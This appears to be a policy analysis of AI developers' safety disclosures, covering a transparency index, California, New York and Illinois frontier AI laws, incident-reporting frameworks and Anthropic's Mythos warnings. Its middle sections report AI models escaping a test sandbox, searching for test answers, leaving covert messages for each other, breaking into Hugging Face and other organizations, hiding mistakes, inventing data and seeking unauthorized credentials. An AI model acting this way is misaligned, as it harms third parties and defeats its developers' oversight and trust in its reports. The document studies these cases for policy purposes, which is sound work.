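Wan and colleagues also changed the questions. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch. They raised the standard for several indicators too. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically optimized for. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores alone how much of any drop is due to harder questions and how much to less disclosure.

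Some of the retreat is certain, however, because companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues give examples of such withdrawals but no total, so the Index supports only the conclusion that several prominent companies became more secretive and that nothing forced the others to be as open as IBM.

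Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they received no score. The researchers scored six other companies that had not submitted reports, but any company they did not score this way could avoid the bottom of the ranking by declining.

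### Why the most open companies did not pull up the rest

Several of the conditions for unraveling fail here. One is that disclosure must not harm the company that makes it. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, including that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing a model's risks could invite legal claims from people it harms.

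These costs fall unevenly. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most 3 each. Wan and colleagues conclude from this range that disclosure is mostly an organizational choice. But IBM estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million, and a developer at the technical frontier probably has more to lose by explaining its methods. One would also expect this pattern if disclosure costs differ between companies, as in the model by Bertomeu and colleagues.

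The companies' safety claims are also hard to verify. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Outsiders could reproduce only IBM's risk tests. Readers of the other reports have to take the companies' word, so a careful developer cannot easily distinguish itself from one that merely writes a reassuring report.

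Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, readers of their disclosures judge the companies against each other and don't penalize one for omitting a subject that its closest rivals also omit.

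### Whether anyone made silence costly

Business customers come closest to penalizing silence. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing, and IBM advertises its answers. This looks more like a reward for disclosure than a penalty for silence. The pattern also rests on only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. Another company declined to take part because, it said, this type of transparency did not suit a business-focused firm.

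Investors seem to have been more forgiving of limited disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored 35 and 46 for transparency, as the most valuable private companies in history. The six established technology companies averaged 41, or 30 without IBM, and the seven start-ups averaged 40. Disclosing little may have lowered some valuations slightly, but these figures show no sign of it.

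In the model, a receiver sees only what the sender discloses. Employees are different because they may already know what their company is hiding and can reveal it. A job applicant is a receiver in the model's sense and could turn down a secretive developer, but there are no figures on how many do.

Governments have the most leverage of anyone to whom AI companies disclose information, and companies have often disclosed to them in private. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. Yet Microsoft had declined to take part in the Index, and xAI had earned no points in it for risk disclosure. Private disclosure reveals less to competitors, and companies find it hard to refuse a government that can buy, regulate or restrict their products. Disclosing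 privately may also make a company's public silence look more innocent, since outsiders can assume that someone competent has seen the results.

### What the laws require

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned expert advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions but must publish evidence that outsiders have ways to check. In July 2025 state senator Scott Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, along these lines, as described in his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

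New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 sets the duties, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
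|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to limit risk |
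| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

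*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), a law firm's summary, treats the three state laws as one template with local variations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists looser thresholds for New York, including 100 casualties instead of the 50 in the other two laws, but these appear to come from the New York Act before it was amended.

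All three states' laws target catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without proper human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about such risks, so they supply the rule against lying that Grossman's argument depends on.

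The companies at the top of the Index largely fall outside the state laws. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. IBM has enough revenue to be covered, but a $10 million model is far too small. The laws therefore apply to the developers that scored in the middle and at the bottom.

### Two explanations for the laws

One explanation is that disclosure had become normal and legislators wrote it into law. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" passed. Anthropic, which had published a model framework for legislators, endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also praises mandatory transparency for holding developers to their safety commitments.

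It is less obvious why a company that already discloses would want a mandate. In the basic model, the company gains nothing from one, because receivers already pay it what it is worth. A mandate does help if some receivers are too trusting, as many were in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, because a silent rival then wins customers that it would lose if they knew the truth. A company may also want rivals to bear the same costs, or prefer a mild law to a harsher one that might come next. Any of these could explain the endorsements, and outsiders can't tell which did.

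Legislators may instead have acted because voluntary disclosure had failed. Companies' disclosures from before any of the state laws took effect help in comparing the two explanations.

| Item | Companies disclosing it in 2025, out of 13 | Who now requires its publication | Which explanation fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks the developer considered | 9 | The three states | Already normal |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 | The three states | Already normal among large American developers |
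| How the developer protects model weights | 8 | The three states | Some of each |
| Risk test results at release | 4 | The three states | Normal for a few, failed for the rest |
| Size of the training data | 5 | The EU | Voluntary disclosure failed |
| Computing power used in training | 2 | Nobody | Neither |

The results of risk tests are the most revealing item. Anthropic, OpenAI and two other companies published them, while Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not. The duty to publish was therefore close to existing practice for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had endorsed state laws, but new for their main rivals. Both explanations are true of this item, depending on the company.

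Protection of weights is also a mixed case because some companies made new disclosures for the Index itself, which made the count of eight higher than the earlier research on the White House pledges would suggest.

Independent audits fit the second explanation best. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York dropped one after fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the California law. Only Illinois kept audits. Audits address the lack of proof that hinders voluntary disclosure, so a developer confident of its record might welcome them, although OpenAI may have had other motives for its endorsement.

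However, the failure of voluntary disclosure was not enough to produce a law. Companies disclosed least about data, computing power and how people use their models, and the state laws barely cover these subjects. Europe requires a public summary of training data, but authors and publishers were already suing developers over that subject. The American laws mostly require all large developers to publish what some of them already did. The first explanation therefore accounts better for what the state laws contain, and the second for why legislators thought a law was necessary.

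### Enforcement and the threat of federal pre-emption

SB 53 holds a company to its own published framework, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. A year after the law passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, were still advising California on basic matters such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. They hope the disclosures will give legislators the evidence for better rules later.

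The most prominent investigation so far began after an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, rather than over a missing document. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on September 30, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office) describes a similar demand by 15 states. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, which Wiener called a mistake. Unlike adverse inference, which requires the state to guess what a company's silence means, a subpoena lets the state order the company to answer.

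Federal law could still replace the California, New York and Illinois laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal transparency duties with a three-year limit on state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft's wording could displace all three state laws.

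On July 23 the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk. It would also let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent danger, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, so Congress has not displaced the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025.

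The effect of federal pre-emption on disclosure would depend on what replaced the state laws. All three states already accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, although Illinois requires that standard to include audits. If Congress instead removed the duties without replacing them, the number of companies that kept publishing would show how much the practice depends on legal requirements.

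California may go beyond disclosure. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a proposal for "speed limits" on AI development.

### Promises that go beyond the law

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Any company can make such a promise, and nobody can check whether the company will keep it until its safety measures do fall behind, so the promise is not a verifiable disclosure. It is closer to the warranties that Grossman thought could substitute for proof. A warranty informs buyers only if breaking it is expensive enough to deter sellers of bad products from offering one.

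The new laws make a developer's published framework binding, but only weakly. A large developer must follow its framework but may change it at any time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to the main duties. The laws also give companies a reason to promise less, since a developer with a vague framework has little to violate. It is unknown whether this incentive influenced Anthropic. SB 53 had been in force for only a few weeks, and a company that pauses alone also loses ground to rivals that continue.

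The withdrawal did draw public criticism. *Nobel and Turing Winners Sign Statement Calling Anthropic Unsafe Before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the statement's organizers cited it nine months later. Critics can more easily point to a promise that a company dropped than to one that a rival never made. That may help keep existing promises in place, but it also makes a cautious company slower to offer new ones.

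Companies still sign general pledges. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI Firms Sign Macron's Paris Call, but Safety Group Says It Lacks Teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Readers can infer very little about a company's safety from whether it signed, because signing required so little.

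### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it, or without ever selling it. Some dangers named in the laws, such as a model escaping its developer's control, can arise without a public release. But a California developer must publish a model report only when it makes a new model available to others.

Unraveling is least likely to help when a company keeps a model to itself. If a company releases a model without a report, everyone can see that the report is missing. But outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, so they cannot hold the company's silence against it, which makes this an extreme case of Dye's model.

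SB 53 partly fills the gap. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries.

Proposals to go further differ mainly in who would be told. In an October 2024 essay for *Time*, Kokotajlo and Ball wanted developers to inform the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model still under development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research, favoured giving information about internal systems to selected recipients, including governments. Public notice would let more people check a company's judgment, but competitors would also learn what is now possible. Disclosure to a government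 would avoid most of that problem, but officials would need the expertise to notice what a summary leaves out.

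## OpenAI's misalignment reports and the problem of undiscovered incidents

Outsiders seldom learn what happens to models that stay inside a company, but they did in July 2026, when two OpenAI models under test, one of them never intended for release, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then published more about its models' misbehaviour than any law clearly required, and in September it promised to keep doing so. Unraveling is harder to apply to incident reports than to safety test results, because the developer with the best record has nothing to report.

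### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off and supposedly no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got online on July 8, searched for the answers to the test, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by its models, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced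 two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21. It had detected part of the activity itself, but it learned that its models were behind the breach only by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw models leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on June 27 led responders to similar activity, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders discovered that the store had been compromised at the administrator level. They shut it down and added restrictions, and testing resumed on July 7, one day before the models got out again. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that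 the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

In the models of disclosure, the sender is a single person who knows all the relevant information. At OpenAI, one team had seen the messages in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand their significance in July. A company can hold evidence for weeks while no one with the authority to publish it knows about it.

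Other companies also shaped what the public learned. On July 28, an executive at the cloud-computing company Modal Labs confirmed that OpenAI's models had also broken into the systems of one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face wanted the complete record of the models' activity and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. The technical report followed on August 26.

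OpenAI also kept a public page on harm to third parties, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it updated in July, August and September. The company explains there that it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developer did not intend. The change of label mattered for disclosure because companies routinely keep security incidents confidential until they have fixed the flaw, whereas researchers elsewhere can use reports of misalignment to check their own models.

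### What OpenAI promised to report

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. The framework covers behaviour such as new ways for models to act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Under the framework, OpenAI favours publishing incidents even when their importance is uncertain.

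*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI expects most of them to be complex cases involving other companies. It may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but security concerns and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the reviewers have wrongly kept a case private can take it to senior leadership.

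The Hugging Face breach would probably have gone on the slowest track, so the firmest deadlines apply to the less serious cases. The deadlines also apply only once somebody has noticed an incident. The six reports include an episode from October 2025, but OpenAI says it observed all the reported behaviour in the previous six months. If both dates are right, at least one incident went unnoticed for about five months or more.

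In the six cases, models hid mistakes, invented data, looked for credentials they weren't permitted to use, put files on the public internet, or exchanged messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. Some of this happened during training, where no customer or victim could have seen it. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the framework could push other developers to adopt similar practices, but said the process remains internal and voluntary.

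### Why a clean record is hard to prove

Unraveling starts with the sender who can prove the best news, but here the best news is that nothing went wrong, which is very hard to prove. A developer that publishes no incident reports may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have found some and kept quiet. This is Dye's missing-evidence case, made harder because any evidence that turns up is bad news.

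Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 developers have had a serious incident, that half of all developers search their records, and that a search always finds any incident. If everyone who finds an incident reports it, 30 developers report and 70 stay silent. Of those 70, 40 had no incident and 30 had one but never searched for it. The chance that a silent developer has had an incident is 43%, down from 60% before any reports. If half of those who find an incident conceal it, the chance is 53%. It stays at 60% only if nobody reports an incident.

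So even receivers who reason perfectly should think slightly better of a silent developer than they did at the start. The penalty for silence is zero or negative, so nothing sets off unraveling.

Given the same numbers, a developer might prefer not to search for incidents. If it does not search, outsiders put the chance of an incident at 43%. If it searches and reports honestly, it has a 60% chance of finding an incident, which raises their estimate to 100%, and a 40% chance of finding nothing, which leaves the estimate at 43% because outsiders cannot see that it searched. On average, searching raises their estimate to 77%. Concern for their reputation for safety therefore gives developers no reason to search, though they have other reasons, such as protecting their own systems.

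This would change if outsiders could see which developers had searched. They would then put the chance of an incident at 60% for a developer that had not searched, and at zero for one that had searched and found nothing. For a developer that searches, the estimate it can expect is also 60% on average, so searching no longer hurts its expected reputation. Developers that searched and found nothing also gain by showing it, which makes the rest look worse. For unraveling to begin, developers therefore have to disclose how hard they searched as well as what they found.

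The number of incidents a developer reports depends partly on how thoroughly it searches, as Anthropic's experience shows. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations' systems. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that two of the three had not noticed. The review missed some runs, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic said in a later assessment that its staff found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A ranking based only on the number of disclosed incidents would have placed Anthropic below a developer that checked a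 few thousand transcripts and found nothing.

Counts are easier to compare when one outsider examines every company's models in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the tests allowed. According to Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

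Readers also cannot tell how OpenAI's six cases compare with those it left out. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may be trivial, and the framework may not cover most of them. But readers of the six reports are like Jiang's investors, who see a good record and do not know when it began.

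### What rival laboratories disclosed

Three rivals reported break-ins by their own models within about two months of OpenAI's announcement, apparently because an outside firm had alerted them rather than because OpenAI had disclosed first. The firm, Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four companies then informed the public separately, with Google last.

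| When, in 2026 | Who disclosed | What brought the incident to light |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | It detected the attack on its own systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | An internal alert, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings |
| July 30 | Anthropic | A review prompted by OpenAI's case and carried out with Irregular |
| Early August | Meta | Irregular had told it in late July |
| September | Google | Irregular had told it in late July |

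Once Irregular knew about the breaches, the developers could no longer count on keeping them secret, whatever anyone inferred from their silence. Anthropic's review comes closest to one company's disclosure leading to another's, because OpenAI's case prompted the review. But a company that hears of a rival's accident has good reason to check its own systems, whether or not the public suspects it of having had one too.

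Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents serves a similar purpose to OpenAI's technical report. But OpenAI's rivals have disclosed only break-ins that outsiders already knew about or might have discovered. OpenAI's September reports also included misbehaviour that only its own staff could have seen. As of early December 2026, no rival appears to have made a similar standing commitment with deadlines.

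It is not known whether customers or investors held Google's delay against it. Officials have so far put the most visible pressure on OpenAI, the company that had disclosed the most, through the California subpoena and the demand from 15 states. OpenAI's breach was also the most serious, so this is not clear evidence that disclosure leads to punishment. It does fit the warning in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

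Some experts suspect that the disclosures served the companies' interests. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's statement about its unreleased model's hacking ability "conveniently serves as an ad for it". A developer that wants to seem technically ahead might welcome publicity about a break-in. That motive explains the September reports less well, because few customers would find a model more appealing after learning that it invented earnings data.

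### Whether the law required a report

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that the definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, at least bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth has three conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

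- The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
- The incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena find the first condition arguable, because the models bypassed restrictions but may have been using every available means to solve the task. The second is probably easier to meet, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They consider the third the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and fell far short of mass casualties.

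They were writing in July, before OpenAI's technical report. In the report, OpenAI called the abilities its models had shown "a critical shift in the security landscape" and described the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. A state lawyer could quote that passage to support the third condition. The question remains open in principle, although Wiener, who sponsored the California law, has treated the break-in as outside its scope.

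The public would not have learned much from a mandatory report, because California requires little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI announced the breach the day after it made the connection and eventually published far more than California requires.

Arnold and Llerena would lower the reporting threshold so that states hear about unexpected or dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt. They also point out that if companies must report only what a risk assessment uncovers, and no rule says how thorough the assessment must be, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They want minimum requirements for assessments, and they suggest regular reports on unreleased models so that the timing of reports does not depend on a company's decision to release a model.

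### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

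The two accounts overlap more than they might seem to, because an employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to pass on. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly.

The underlying disagreement is about who controls what an outside evaluator learns. Evaluators can supply the missing proof that a developer has searched properly for incidents. OpenAI had METR and another research group, Redwood Research, review its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing material for METR. But a clean report is weaker evidence if the developer alone decides what its staff may tell the evaluator. Some control is unavoidable, because developers have legitimate secrets, including security flaws that others could exploit.

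The framework OpenAI had published three weeks earlier lets overruled employees appeal within the company, to senior leadership. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of leaving oversight to the developers. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who are unsure what they could be dismissed for may flag fewer cases, and the framework depends on employees to flag them.

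### Confidential reporting in aviation

In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report their own mistakes to the long-established Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives around 100,000 reports a year. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) review reporting in nine safety-critical industries and call the system the gold standard for voluntary systems run by an agency that is not a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed the running of the system to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences.

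NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. The reporter gets back a dated slip as proof of filing. Under a 2021 advisory circular, the FAA also offers limited immunity. It may still record a violation it learns of from someone else, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. Accidents, crimes, and cases that show a pilot to be unqualified get no protection.

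A pilot who briefly strays from the assigned altitude may not know whether a controller noticed. If reports were public and went to the FAA, the pilot would do best to say nothing. Confidentiality removes most of the risk of reporting, and immunity gives the pilot a reason to report, because the report slip protects the pilot's licence if the controller did notice. In the random-cost model described earlier, the disclosure cost has become negative, so the pilot reports even though the news is bad.

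Passengers cannot use the database to find out which airline makes the most mistakes, because the system deliberately pools the reporters. Wei and Heim observe that few systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible, because fines deter the reports needed for learning. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

### What would carry over to AI developers

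The separation between the agency that collects reports and the one that punishes would be fairly easy to copy. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for five large developers by agreement, and could plausibly receive reports from them too. The distinction between mishaps and accidents would also apply to AI. Most of the incidents in OpenAI's September reports resemble the altitude error because they revealed a weakness without causing known serious harm. The Hugging Face breach had a victim and looks more like an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but has no power to regulate, may be the better precedent for accidents. Wei and Heim report that companies cooperate with it partly to get access to its findings.

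Anonymity would be much harder to preserve. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a useful report would often describe a model or test well enough to identify its developer. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports into anonymous totals. But with so few companies, even totals can reveal a lot. If five developers report 40 incidents between them and three have already published 31, anyone can work out that the other two had nine between them.

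Immunity is valuable only to someone who would otherwise face a penalty. Pilots risk their licences over small errors, while an AI developer whose incident falls outside the narrow state definitions risks no fine for not reporting it. A confidential system would therefore attract more reports if the law required some incidents to be reported, or if developers feared lawsuits that reporting could protect them from.

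The person at risk also differs. The pilot who reports a mistake is usually the one who made it, and the FAA can promise not to punish them. An AI researcher who reports a model's behaviour has more to fear from their employer, but a regulator's promise does not bind that employer. Protection would have to cover dismissal and specify which confidential material a researcher may hand over. Wei and Heim point out that sharing details of security flaws carries risks that sharing safety lessons does not, and the Hugging Face case involved both.

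Pilots generally know when they have made a mistake, or find out soon afterwards, but a developer may have to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to discover what its models did. Confidentiality would make it less damaging to report what the search finds, but a developer can still save money by not searching.

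## Warnings about dangerous capabilities: Claude Mythos Preview and rival laboratories

Incident reports describe what a model did wrong, but a developer may also discover that a model is dangerously good at something. Warning others about that capability also reveals the developer's technical strength. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

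Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description that does not reveal it. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can check that it matches the code published in April. This would make its claims verifiable later without helping attackers in the meantime.

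Anthropic also withheld the model and had no plans for a general release. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

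In a podcast two weeks after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the way Anthropic had presented the model "fear-based marketing".

### Defenders and rivals hear the same warning

Defenders need early notice because attackers have less to do. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race and finds that giving both sides a new AI model at once leaves the attacker's advantage intact. Keeping the model from both sides gives defenders no head start either, but letting defenders use it first does. The paper's estimates of each side's abilities come from polling a panel of language models, so its numbers are rough. It also cites a real case,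 Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

Rivals, meanwhile, learn from the warning that a competitor has built a model that can do this. In April, Google and Microsoft belonged to both audiences, since they develop their own models and were also among Anthropic's partners.

In the basic theory of unraveling, senders want receivers to think as highly of them as possible. A laboratory with a dangerous model wants defenders to believe in the danger, but it may not want rivals to know how far ahead it is. If so, the laboratory with the biggest lead has the most to lose by disclosing its capabilities.

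### A model of warnings that provoke a race

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works out what follows. A laboratory, A, tests its model and privately learns three things:

- whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, which Ding calls a hazard
- whether A is advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up
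- what it would cost to report the hazard, for example to have outsiders validate it or to remove details that would help attackers. This cost, k, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.

If there is no hazard, A has nothing to report. If there is one, A either warns or stays silent. Defenders act on a warning, which proves the hazard exists but contains no direct information about A's progress. A rival laboratory, B, sees the warning or the silence and either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

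Accelerating is worth more to B if A is advanced, because B then has a lead to close. But a confirmed hazard also makes accelerating riskier for B. Suppose accelerating brings B a benefit of 10 if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. Accelerating also lowers B's payoff by 2, and a confirmed hazard lowers its expected payoff by another 3 because of possible accidents. After a confirmed hazard, B then expects to gain from accelerating only if it believes the probability that A is advanced is above (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5. Ding calls this break-even belief u.

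A receives a reward b for reporting. This includes the benefit to A of preventing accidents and anything an outsider adds, such as a subsidy. If B accelerates, A loses K_H if it is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, if it is not. When B accelerates after a share x of warnings, A reports if

k ≤ b − K × x

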